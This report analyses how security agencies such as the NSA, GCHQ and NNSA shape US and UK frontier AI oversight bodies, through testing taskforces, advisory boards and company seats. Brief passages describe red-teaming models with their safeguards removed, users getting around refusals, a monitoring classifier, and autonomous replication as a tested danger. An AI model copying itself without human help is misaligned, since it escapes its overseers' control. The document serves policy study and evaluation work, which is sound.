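# How national security institutions influence the governance of frontier AI safety

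## The security agencies, the oversight bodies and why they work together

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Since late 2023, Britain and the United States have each run a small government body that tests these models for danger, often before their public release. Both are AI safety oversight bodies, meaning organisations that test, advise on or supervise frontier AI for risk, whether or not they can compel anyone. Both began in civilian departments and work with national security institutions: defence ministries, armed forces, intelligence agencies, their laboratories, and the White House or cabinet offices that coordinate them.

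### The security agencies

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency. It intercepts foreign communications, breaks into computers, and protects the government's own secret networks. Its AI unit is on the defensive side. According to NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, the unit promotes the secure development and adoption of AI in national security systems and the defence industry, and looks for weaknesses in AI systems that an adversary could exploit. The unit's name reflects the US government's new use of "super intelligence" for all AI, a term some experts find more aspirational than accurate, as Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. The NSA now has a part both in protecting models from attackers and in the separate job of finding out whether a model could help an attacker. Its role is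 most direct under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which lets its director decide which models cross a classified threshold of cyber ability, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains.

GCHQ is the NSA's British counterpart and close partner. Its public arm, the National Cyber Security Centre, advises companies and citizens on defending their systems. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory does research for the UK Ministry of Defence, including work at Porton Down on protecting against nerve agents and dangerous pathogens. When the British government renamed its AI institute in February 2025, it listed the laboratory among the institute's partners.

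The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office exists to get data and AI into use across the US armed forces. That makes it both a potential customer for frontier models and a source of people who can test them. Three of the Department of Energy's national laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) design and maintain US nuclear weapons, while others mainly do civilian science. The three weapons laboratories hold much of what the government knows about how a nuclear weapon works and where an amateur trying to build one would fail.

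### The two oversight bodies

The UK AI Security Institute was founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its current name in February 2025. It grew out of a Foundation Model Taskforce that started work in April 2023. OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes it as the first government-backed AI safety body in the world. The institute evaluates models before and after release, publishes reports and methods, and builds testing tools that other governments can use. It says it has over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

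For most of its existence, the AI Security Institute was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its website still describes it that way. On 22 July 2026 the prime minister broke up that department. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) assigned the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, along with AI strategy and the job of spreading AI through the public sector. The fact sheet gives no date for the transfer, but by September the Cabinet Office was announcing the institute's new vice-chair, in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The Cabinet Office has also traditionally housed the officials who coordinate intelligence and security policy, so the institute has probably moved closer to them, though the move alone is not evidence of how the institute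 behaves.

The American body also dates from November 2023, when Vice President Kamala Harris announced it around the time of the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and since autumn 2026 has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In this report, "the US center" refers to the body under all three names. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency.

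Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher who worked at the center from April 2024 to January 2025, gives the best insider account of its early days. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025), Reich recalled that Congress never authorised the center or gave it a budget, and that the Commerce Department paid for it out of "couch change". He was roughly its fifth hire and thought one of his main qualifications was that Stanford, not the government, paid his salary. The center has stayed small. In November 2026, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), called it "tiny" and noted that it had no permanent leader.

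The center is still formally part of the Commerce Department, but the White House has become more involved with it. In October 2026 the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by the news site The Information. Reuters added that the commerce secretary had invited the White House heads of science policy and cyber policy to help manage the center. A month later the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026), that a White House office had recently asked the center's officials to report to it informally. These accounts rest largely on unnamed sources and describe requests and plans. They do not establish that any test results changed.

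Neither body can force a company to hand over a model. No Act of Parliament gives the UK institute that power, and the US center's mandate, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, provides only for "voluntary agreements" with developers. Reich thinks companies cooperate out of self-interest. Outside testing lets a company say that it isn't the only judge of its own models, and it may give the company some protection if a model later causes a disaster and someone sues. Reich was not present when the White House negotiated the first commitments in 2023, so he is inferring the companies' motives, though the inference is plausible. To his knowledge, no company had withdrawn by the time he left, in the last days of the Biden administration.

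### How a pre-deployment evaluation works

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before the public can use it. The US records show the procedure most clearly.

The process starts with an agreement, such as the memoranda of understanding that the US center signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Under the terms recorded in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the center would get access to each company's major new models before and after release, and would work with the companies on research into how to measure and reduce risks. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding. More detailed documents set out how testers would access the models and when each side could share what it learned.

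On 5 May 2026 the center added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the center had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* identifies those earlier partners as Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta appears in neither announcement, although the OECD lists it among the developers whose models the UK institute has evaluated.

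Next the company provides the model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse requests such as one for a nerve agent recipe. If the model refuses every request, testers learn that the safeguards worked during that test, but little about the model's underlying capabilities. The evaluators want to measure those capabilities because users often find ways around refusals, and thieves who stole a model could remove its safeguards. The evaluators can test the ordinary version separately to see how hard its safeguards are to defeat.

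The tests vary with the danger. For cyber risk, evaluators can let a model attack a practice network and record how far it gets. For biological or chemical risk, they can question it on the steps of making a weapon, or compare people who have the model's help with people who do not. The difference between the two groups is called "uplift", and it is hard to measure well because results depend on who the participants are, how long they have and what else they can look up. The US center was still working out its advice on the subject in late 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a first public draft on 24 November and asked for comments by 22 February.

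In the last step, the company receives a report with feedback and decides for itself what to change. Under the 2024 agreements, the US center planned to give this feedback together with the UK institute, so a British body could help advise an American company about its model. Officials elsewhere in the US government may also learn the results, because evaluators from other agencies can join the tests and one stated purpose of the 2026 agreements is to give the government a clear understanding of what AI can do.

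The public learns by far the least from the center's evaluations. By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40, some of them on advanced models that the companies had not released, and evaluations of that kind may leave no public record. The center does publish some work, such as an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026 that anyone can download. The Associated Press reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. The center did release its draft on uplift about two weeks after that story, but the draft covers method and does not show how any particular model performed.

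The company can release its model whatever the report contains, and a good result does not serve as a licence. Reich said the center's staff worried about looking like a "safety certification agency" when they ran only a narrow range of tests on a few specific risks and did not address ordinary uses of AI.

### Why the tests draw in security agencies

Testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon requires knowing the right answers, and much of that knowledge is secret. A civilian tester can ask a model about uranium enrichment and get a fluent answer, but only someone who knows the classified physics and engineering can tell whether that answer would speed up a weapons programme or mislead it. The test questions may also be secret, because a good list of them shows which steps are hard.

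Cyber tests raise a similar difficulty. Public exercises show whether a model can find known kinds of flaw in software. The NSA and GCHQ are better placed to judge whether its skills would matter against a well-defended target, because attacking and defending such targets is their job. In biology and chemistry, much of the relevant science is in open journals, and university researchers can write demanding tests from it. But they usually don't know what past weapons programmes got wrong or what intelligence agencies think present-day groups are attempting.

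People who handle secret material need security clearances, which take months to obtain, and rooms and computers approved for it. Defence and intelligence agencies already have all of these. A body with a handful of staff and no budget of its own could hardly have put them in place in its first year, so it almost inevitably had to borrow them once anyone decided that these risks should come first.

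According to Reich's chronology, the topics for testing were chosen before the center existed. When the White House negotiated the voluntary commitments in 2023, the planned tests already focused on biological and chemical weapons, nuclear access and cyberattacks, along with some other dangers such as autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself without human help. The later arrival of defence and intelligence staff therefore cannot, on its own, explain the original choice of topics. Security institutions may still have influenced that choice, since the White House is itself one of the offices that coordinate security policy.

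In the United States, this borrowing happens through a standing taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced it on 20 November 2024, as part of carrying out a presidential memorandum on AI and national security. The US center chairs it. The founding members from the Department of Defense included the Pentagon's AI office and the NSA. The Department of Energy joined with ten of its national laboratories, and the Department of Homeland Security with its cybersecurity agency. The National Institutes of Health, a medical research agency, was the only health body. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

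The taskforce covers nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Its members contribute expertise, equipment and other resources, and together they develop new tests, assess risks and carry out red-teaming exercises, in which testers act as attackers. Outside staff can also take part in the center's evaluations of company models, and they regularly give feedback through the taskforce.

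A civilian body chairs the taskforce, while most of the founding members come from departments with defence or security duties. The announcement does not say how the taskforce settles disagreements or whether a member can stop the others from publishing, so it is hard to tell how much influence the chair has. The center's mandate gives it the lead in unclassified evaluations. The May 2026 agreements also support testing in classified environments, but the announcement does not say who leads that work.

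An oversight body that depends on security agencies for knowledge it cannot get elsewhere may do better work because of them, but it may also find it harder to go against their wishes. This raises questions about independence, priorities and perceived legitimacy. Can these bodies choose what to investigate, reach their own findings and publish them without another party's permission? Do their ties to the agencies change how much staff time, testing and publication each kind of risk receives? Do the people whom frontier AI affects, including those outside Britain and the United States, believe that these bodies have a right to their role and use it properly?

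## What counts as influence, and how it differs from cooperation and capture

Ties between national security institutions and AI governance bodies do not by themselves show influence. An intelligence officer who joins an oversight body may change nothing there, or may improve it. Commentators loosely apply "influence", "capture" and "securitization" to all such cases, though the terms mean different things and each requires different evidence.

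### Cooperation and influence

Cooperation is joint work in which each party keeps control of its own decisions. Influence is a change in an oversight body's decisions that would not have happened without the national security institution. "Decisions" covers what the body tests, concludes and publishes, and whom it hires. Because the definition concerns only cause, influence can be good or bad, intended or unintended.

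Influence and cooperation often occur together. Suppose a civilian tester asks a weapons physicist to check a set of questions about uranium enrichment, and rewrites half of them on the physicist's advice. That is both cooperation and influence, and the influence is probably useful. If the physicist approves every question, there is cooperation without influence. Influence can also occur without cooperation, as when a director shelves a report because she expects the NSA to object, though nobody at the NSA has mentioned it. This kind is the hardest to find because it involves no letter or meeting.

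### Capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a demanding standard. In their definition, capture exists when an industry, by its own "intent and action", consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests. Anyone who alleges it should therefore show three things:

- a model of the public interest, stated clearly enough that someone could prove it wrong;
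- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

An industry's gain from a rule does not prove capture, because the industry may gain by coincidence, through the regulator's mistake, or as a by-product of a good rule. Carpenter and Moss give the example of an 1892 letter in which the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney expected the commission that supervised the railroads to come to share their view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it is only one interested observer's prediction and is not evidence of what the commission later did.

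Capture also comes in degrees. It is weak if the public is still better off with the regulator than without it, and strong if the public would do better to abolish or replace the regulator. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is fairly common. They use "corrosive capture" for when firms get rules weakened or left unenforced, and "cultural capture", a term from the legal scholar James Kwak, for when officials absorb an industry's assumptions and vocabulary. They hold even cultural capture to the full standard of harm and intent, and accept that this will miss some real cases because they think false diagnoses are far more common.

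Writing on regulatory capture in AI mostly concerns companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulation drifts towards concentrated industry groups because they have more resources and a greater stake in the outcome than the general public. Fast innovation makes this worse, as does a regulator that knows less than the firms it regulates. Some of the argument also applies to security agencies, which know things that civilian testers do not. Carpenter and Moss accept that interests other than industry can capture a regulator. In this report, capture therefore means lasting influence that turns a body from its public mandate towards the interest of the party exerting it, and Carpenter and Moss's requirement for evidence of intent still applies.

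The public interest is harder to identify when the party exerting influence is another arm of the state. A defence ministry has its own public mandate, and preventing nuclear terrorism is in the public interest on almost any account, so a shift towards what the ministry wants may not harm the public. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests reading the public interest from statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. Congress never authorised the US center, so this approach helps little there. The nearest substitute is the body's published mandate, which the government can rewrite. A body that follows a lawfully rewritten mandate is not captured, even if an agency likes the result, though one can still ask who persuaded the government to rewrite it.

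An agency that also buys and uses AI may want a new model quickly, or a version with fewer refusals. It may also prefer to keep quiet about a flaw that it could exploit in an adversary's systems. An oversight body, by contrast, may be required to favour delay, stronger safeguards and publication. The agency then looks more like the regulated industry in the older theory of capture, since it could gain from lenient testing of a product it wants to use. These motives are only possible, and even a real one would not show that an agency had acted on it.

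Security agencies can also classify information, restrict who takes part in a programme and control how others understand it, as *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) points out. Companies lack these powers. A memo that would prove an agency's intent may itself be secret, so a researcher who fails to find one learns less than they would from the same search about a company, but still has no proof of capture.

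### Securitization

Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat so grave that it justifies setting aside normal debate and procedure. The idea comes from Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, whose book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) is the main text of the Copenhagen School. In their account, someone with authority declares that something with a claim to survival, usually the state, faces an existential threat. This "securitizing move" succeeds if the relevant audience, which may be the public or a small elite, accepts it and so allows emergency measures. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) gives the example of traffic accidents, which kill many more people each year than terrorism does. Governments treat the accidents as a fact of life but have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and war.

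The book is less clear about whether emergency measures must follow. Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures*, found that some passages require the measures themselves and others require only the argument for them. She adds that liberal democracies seldom suspend their own rules and tend instead to pass new laws or apply existing security powers to a new problem. Her replacement test has three steps: someone names a threat that justifies a response, that person or someone under their instruction then changes what they do, and they justify the change by the same threat. The test is practical because each step can leave a public record. It is also very broad, since almost any security policy with a stated reason will pass.

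Evidence that an issue has been securitized does not establish that a security agency securitized it. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, citing technologies essential to national security. Anthropic cut off every customer to avoid breaking the order. RUSI describes this as securitization of access to frontier AI, but the order came from the head of a civilian department, the same one that houses the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Companies also use national security language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) shows that leading AI firms adopted it in their submissions on the federal AI Action Plan.

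Recent research on AI mostly studies texts. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) tagged passages in 25 American documents and statements from government, technical organisations and the press. They used 30 codes and counted how often these appeared, alone and together. Some texts had a threat logic, which names an adversary and supports exceptional measures. Others had a risk logic, which describes possible harms and supports precaution through ordinary regulation. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, "militarization" made up 10.67% of the codes applied and "regulation" 3.34%. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "militarization" made up 1.60% and "regulation" 20.32%.

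The contrast fits the idea that security bodies talk about AI in terms of enemies, but it fits equally well with a difference between the Trump and Biden administrations. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells say they cannot tell from their material which explanation is right. They also found threat language outside government, in the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction. They do not treat national security framing as always harmful. A state that protects itself by making developers limit AI's dangerous biological capabilities may also protect other countries.

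Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China by measuring which words appear within 15 words of each other. "Safety" was closest to "health" in the European texts and to "robustness" in the American ones, while the Chinese word for both safety and security was closest to "stability". The American result is weak evidence that American policy up to 2025 treated safety as an engineering matter, because by their count "robustness" appears in only 15 of the overlapping stretches of text, about what a single use of the word would produce. Guo and Zhang also caution that policy texts may differ from what officials do.

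### From a tie to a harm in five premises

Carpenter and Moss complain that most allegations of capture never specify a causal claim. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, in The New Rambler Review, identifies this as the reason for their stricter definition. The full argument for capture has five premises when applied to ties between security agencies and oversight bodies.

| Premise | Evidence it needs | Commonest error |
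|---|---|---|
| 1. A tie exists. | A dated record, such as an appointment, contract or signed agreement | Counting a plan or a past job as a current tie |
| 2. The tie gives the agency the means to affect decisions. | Its terms: votes, vetoes, conditions on money, control of information | Taking presence for power |
| 3. The agency's interest differs from the body's mandate. | Documents on what each wanted in the decision at issue | Assuming that security and the public interest always conflict, or never do |
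| 4. A decision moved. | Plans, budgets, staffing or publications from before and after | Reading a change of direction from a new name or a speech |
| 5. It would not have moved otherwise. | Drafts, minutes, testimony, or a comparison with similar bodies that lack the tie | Taking whatever followed the tie for its effect |

A claim of influence rests on premises 4 and 5, while premises 1 and 2 explain how the influence could have worked. A claim of harm also requires premise 3, and the decision must have moved towards the agency's interest to the detriment of the mandate. A claim of capture requires all five premises, plus evidence of persistence and intent.

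Records are usually available only for the first premise. The TRAINS taskforce, for example, has a public list of members but no public rules on who can block publication. The fourth is the premise critics most often assert before they have evidence for it. When the British institute changed its name in 2025, the AI Now Institute wrote that the British institute's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory "heralds" a government turn towards frontier AI in defence and national security. That may have been a good forecast, but confirming it would require looking at what the British institute worked on afterwards.

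The fifth premise is the hardest. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll, who observed that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who searches for winners will find some. Likewise, some agency will welcome almost any decision about AI testing. Once large firms had paid to comply with American limits on cotton dust in workplaces, they stopped asking for changes. The economist W. Kip Viscusi concluded that they wanted to keep newcomers out, but Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, public support or the general difficulty of changing American policy would explain the same facts.

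Influence through shared assumptions is even harder to trace. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) looks for industry influence in six US Senate hearings. It sorts witnesses by the interests they represented and codes the understandings of AI that dominated the discussion. This method can show that senators and witnesses shared assumptions, but a researcher would need earlier records of who held those assumptions first and how they spread to show that one group introduced them.

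### One story told three ways

Imagine an oversight body that studies, among other things, whether AI models discriminate by race or sex. In May an officer from a signals intelligence agency joins its staff. By September the body has dropped its research on bias and moved the team working on it to cyberattacks.

In one version, the officer has orders to say that the agency will withdraw its secret test questions unless the bias team moves, and the director gives in. All five premises hold if the mandate still covers bias. This is harmful influence, but a single decision is not yet capture. It would become capture if the agency deliberately did the same thing repeatedly.

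In another version, the officer circulates a study showing that current models can break into hospital networks, and points out that two universities already run better tests for bias. The staff check both claims, find them correct and vote to move. This is also influence, because without her the research would have continued. But the body judged the matter for itself and could have refused without penalty, so there is no sign of harm. The case is less clear if the study is secret and only the director may read it, or if the officer shows her colleagues only the studies that favour cyber work. One test is whether the same evidence from a university would have led to the same vote. If not, the staff were probably persuaded partly by the officer's position.

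In the last version, a minister removed bias from the body's remit in March, and the body then hired the officer because it needed cyber experts. The tie resulted from the decision, so the officer cannot have caused the decision. If the minister invoked a grave threat to skip the usual consultation, that was securitization, whether or not the agency applied any pressure. An investigator should still find out who advised the minister in February, because the same agency could have worked through a different channel, though showing that would require separate evidence.

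Whether the case is influence, cooperation or capture, an outsider sees the same hire in May and the same gap in the next annual report. They could tell which it was from the director's correspondence, the staff's minutes and the date of the minister's letter.

### The nuclear classifier

Expertise and influence can coincide. In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons and tries to stop the spread of such weapons. NNSA staff spent a year attacking Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment to see what nuclear knowledge the models would reveal. Anthropic and the NNSA then built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into harmless and concerning ones. In August 2025, Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear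 chats* reported that Anthropic had started using the classifier on a limited share of Claude's traffic.

NNSA first drew up a list of warning signs that separate weapons work from talk of nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list's secrecy level low enough to share it with Anthropic. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, wrote artificial test conversations and ran them through it. NNSA checked the scores against the correct labels, Anthropic made adjustments, and they repeated the cycle. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 test prompts and that Anthropic used artificial ones to protect its users' privacy.

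In this preliminary test the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were right. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the 300 prompts were harmful and only about 80 were harmless. A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of 3 or 4% could still raise none in 80 prompts. In real traffic, where weapons queries are rare, that rate would produce many more false alarms than catches. Anthropic gave no error rate for real traffic, but it did find false alarms after deployment, on conversations about news from the Middle East. A second tool cleared them by reviewing several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

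Anthropic is a company, not an oversight body, but the five premises still apply to it. Its tie to NNSA is on record. That tie gave NNSA the means to affect the result, because the agency wrote the list of warning signs and judged the labels, and Anthropic had no comparable knowledge. Anthropic's deployment of the classifier was the decision that changed. Anthropic probably would not have built the same classifier alone, since it says the sensitivity of nuclear information makes such risks hard for a private company to assess. NNSA therefore influenced Anthropic by supplying expertise.

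The argument for harm fails at the third premise, at least on present evidence. Both NNSA and Anthropic wanted to keep weapons knowledge from spreading. Their interests could diverge over false alarms, because an overly broad list would hinder students and engineers but do little harm to the agency. However, nothing on record shows that NNSA pushed for such a list. Anthropic also kept control over whether to deploy the classifier and whether to treat flagged conversations as harmless.

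When Anthropic announced a later partnership with the Energy Department, it listed the classifier among its past projects there and said it hoped to expand its work across American research institutions. The department therefore provides safety advice and could also become a large customer. That gives Anthropic a reason to please it, though the classifier would have been worth building anyway.

Anthropic has also offered the approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. If they adopt it in partnership with NNSA, the agency's view of what makes a nuclear conversation suspicious could become the standard for much of the industry. A civilian oversight body with security-cleared staff could check whether the list is too broad, but neither Anthropic's account nor the press reports mention such a body taking part.

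## Seats on advisory boards

An advisory seat lets its holder hear about a body's plans and comment on them, but not vote on or veto its decisions. Advisers usually keep a job elsewhere and attend a few meetings a year.

Advice can still turn into policy. An adviser who proposes a topic may get it into the work plan and displace another. Officials short of time may copy an adviser's draft into the final text. A respected adviser also vouches for a new body by joining it, which helps the body recruit staff and gain access to companies and secret facilities. Advisers also see plans early, when changes are easy to make. For example, an agency head who learns in March what a body will test in June has three months to help or object before outsiders know of the plan.

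### The UK taskforce's board

The Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of the UK institute, set up its advisory board before it had done much testing. Its first progress report named seven initial members (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023).

| Member | Main post in September 2023 | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor at the Université de Montréal | AI research |
| Paul Christiano | Co-founder of the Alignment Research Center | AI research |
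| Matt Collins | Deputy National Security Adviser | National security |
| Anne Keast-Butler | Director of GCHQ | National security |
| Alex van Someren | Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security | National security |
| Helen Stokes-Lampard | Chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges | Medicine |
| Matt Clifford (vice-chair) | Prime minister's joint representative for the AI Safety Summit | Government and technology investment |

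Three of the seven initial members of the taskforce's advisory board (43%) held national security posts, while two worked in AI research. All three were serving officials, so their institutions had a direct channel to the taskforce. The 43% figure covers only the initial members. The taskforce promised to add more, and three from other fields would have cut the share to 30%.

The taskforce explained the board's mix of members by saying that several risks from frontier AI "touch areas of national security". It had already chosen cyberattacks and biological threats as its main examples of danger, so the board is very unlikely to have made that choice, though the same officials may have advised ministers earlier. The taskforce's early agenda was wider than its board might suggest, since it also brought in two people from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to develop tests of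 AI's social effects.

The progress report contains no voting rules or terms of reference for the board. Ian Hogarth, the taskforce's chair, reported to the prime minister and the technology secretary, which suggests the board could advise but not overrule him. In a 2024 review of its first year, the UK institute (AISI) still listed Bengio, Keast-Butler and Collins as external advisers. It named only those three, so an updated share cannot be calculated from the review.

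### The National Security Commission on AI

The United States tried a larger version of this arrangement in 2018, before frontier models became a public concern, when Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to recommend how the country should use AI in defence and security. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt led the 15-member panel, as Bloomberg Law's *AI Panel Led by Former Google Head Must Meet in Open* (2020) reported. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice-chair. The other members included Safra Catz, who ran Oracle; Andy Jassy, who then ran Amazon Web Services; and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft.

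All three of those companies sold computing services to the government and stood to gain if agencies bought more AI. Technology executives were advising the security agencies, and both groups could benefit from the same recommendation. This complicates the idea that security agencies use advisory boards to steer civilians.

The commission had no power to make law, but Congress put several of its early proposals into the defence authorisation act for 2021, before the commission had published its final report. One provision set up a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource, which would give academic researchers shared computing power. Another made the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center report to the deputy defence secretary. The commission's final report included draft legislation that Congress could easily copy. But researchers at Stanford had also campaigned for shared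 computing, so Congress might have acted on that proposal without the commission.

At first, outsiders could learn little about how the commission reached its advice. Lawfare quoted a commentator who complained that the public knew only that "appointed people met to discuss these very topics". In September 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a non-profit research organisation, sued, alleging in its *Complaint for Injunctive, Mandamus, and Declaratory Relief* (2019) that the commission had broken two transparency laws. The Freedom of Information Act lets people request records that an agency holds. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires many advisory groups to announce their meetings, admit the public and publish their papers without waiting for a request.

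In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Judge Trevor McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to dismiss EPIC's freedom of information claims, and the commission began releasing past records the next month. McFadden sided with EPIC again in *EPIC v. AI Commission* (2020), ruling that a body subject to freedom of information law could also be subject to the rules for outside advisers. Those rules applied to the commissioners because they were not federal employees.

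The commission then scheduled its first public plenary meeting for 20 July 2020, according to EPIC (2020). That was almost ten months after the lawsuit began and about seven months before the final report. The two sides settled in July 2021 (EPIC, 2021). The case opened the commission's records, but the commission had already worked in private for much of the period in which it chose its topics.

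### The "fairly balanced" rule and its gaps

Since 1972, the Federal Advisory Committee Act has required a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the committee's functions. Each committee must have a charter and keep detailed minutes. The appointing agency must guard against undue influence from special interests and from the agency itself.

Congress did not define a fair balance, and judges have disagreed about whether courts can enforce one. The balance required depends largely on how an agency words the committee's job. A committee on protecting power stations from cyberattack could pass as balanced without anyone who studies discrimination, but leaving out that expertise would be harder to defend if the job were "AI safety".

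The Act also has larger gaps. It does not cover committees made up entirely of federal employees, so it probably excludes the TRAINS taskforce, through which defence and intelligence staff help the US center test models. It exempts committees that advise the CIA or the Director of National Intelligence, and it lets other agencies close meetings to discuss classified matters. It does not apply to British boards or companies' private advisers.

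Enforcing the Act often depends on lawsuits by outside groups, which can't sue over a committee they don't know exists. In March 2025, for example, an environmental group sued the Interior Department over an alleged "flagrant violation" of the Act, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Center for Biological Diversity v. U.S. Department of Interior*.

### The Homeland Security board

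In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security created an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board to advise its secretary on AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids and pipelines. The department's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024) described the board's duties as "solely advisory". The secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, used a power in the law that created the department to exempt the board from the Federal Advisory Committee Act because of its sensitive subject matter.

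The department promised a balanced membership anyway, but outsiders could not use the Act to hold it to that promise. Mayorkas chose the members, could dismiss them at will and chaired the meetings, but had no vote. The members served as representatives of outside interests, not as temporary government employees, so the conflict-of-interest rules for such employees did not apply to them.

SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024) reproduces the department's full list of 22 board members. A majority of 13 (59%) ran companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and one defence contractor, Northrop Grumman. Four members led civil rights or technology policy groups, three held public office and two came from research institutions. None was a serving defence or intelligence official.

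The board had one clear effect on policy. Its members identified a need for guidance on who should do what to keep AI in infrastructure safe, and the department responded with a voluntary framework, which Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024) describes. Mayorkas credited the members with informing the text. The department advised developers to check for bias and protect privacy as well as test models for dangerous capabilities, so advice to a security department could extend beyond a narrow idea of security.

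The board lasted less than a year. On 20 January 2025, the first day of the second Trump administration, acting secretary Benjamine Huffman dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees. He gave the reasons in a memo as ending the misuse of resources and putting national security first, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*. The Department of Homeland Security formally abolished the AI board and seven other bodies on 7 March, according to its *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025).

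In *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), a former adviser to DHS predicted that new committees would tell the department only what it or President Trump wanted to hear. In a letter published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), a senator accepted that presidents may choose their own advisers, but predicted that removing everyone before replacements were ready would interrupt security work. The dismissals show that an advisory seat is weak when the person receiving the advice can abolish it, which is some evidence against treating the seat as a secure influence over policy.

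### Seats inside AI companies

AI companies have also given seats to former security officials, and some of these seats carry far more power than advisory ones. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led both the NSA and US Cyber Command, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. OpenAI (2024) cited his cybersecurity experience and the need to protect its systems and model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. He also joined the board's Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI had set up two weeks earlier to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024).

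By November 2025 the committee could halt the release of a model it judged unsafe, as well as make recommendations, according to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025). As one of its four members, Nakasone had a say over releases, a kind of decision-making power that none of the government boards had. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, would not tell O'Brien whether it had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

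Nakasone still held both seats in June 2026, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). OpenAI's *Our structure* lists him as one of eight directors of the foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. The foundation's board appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time.

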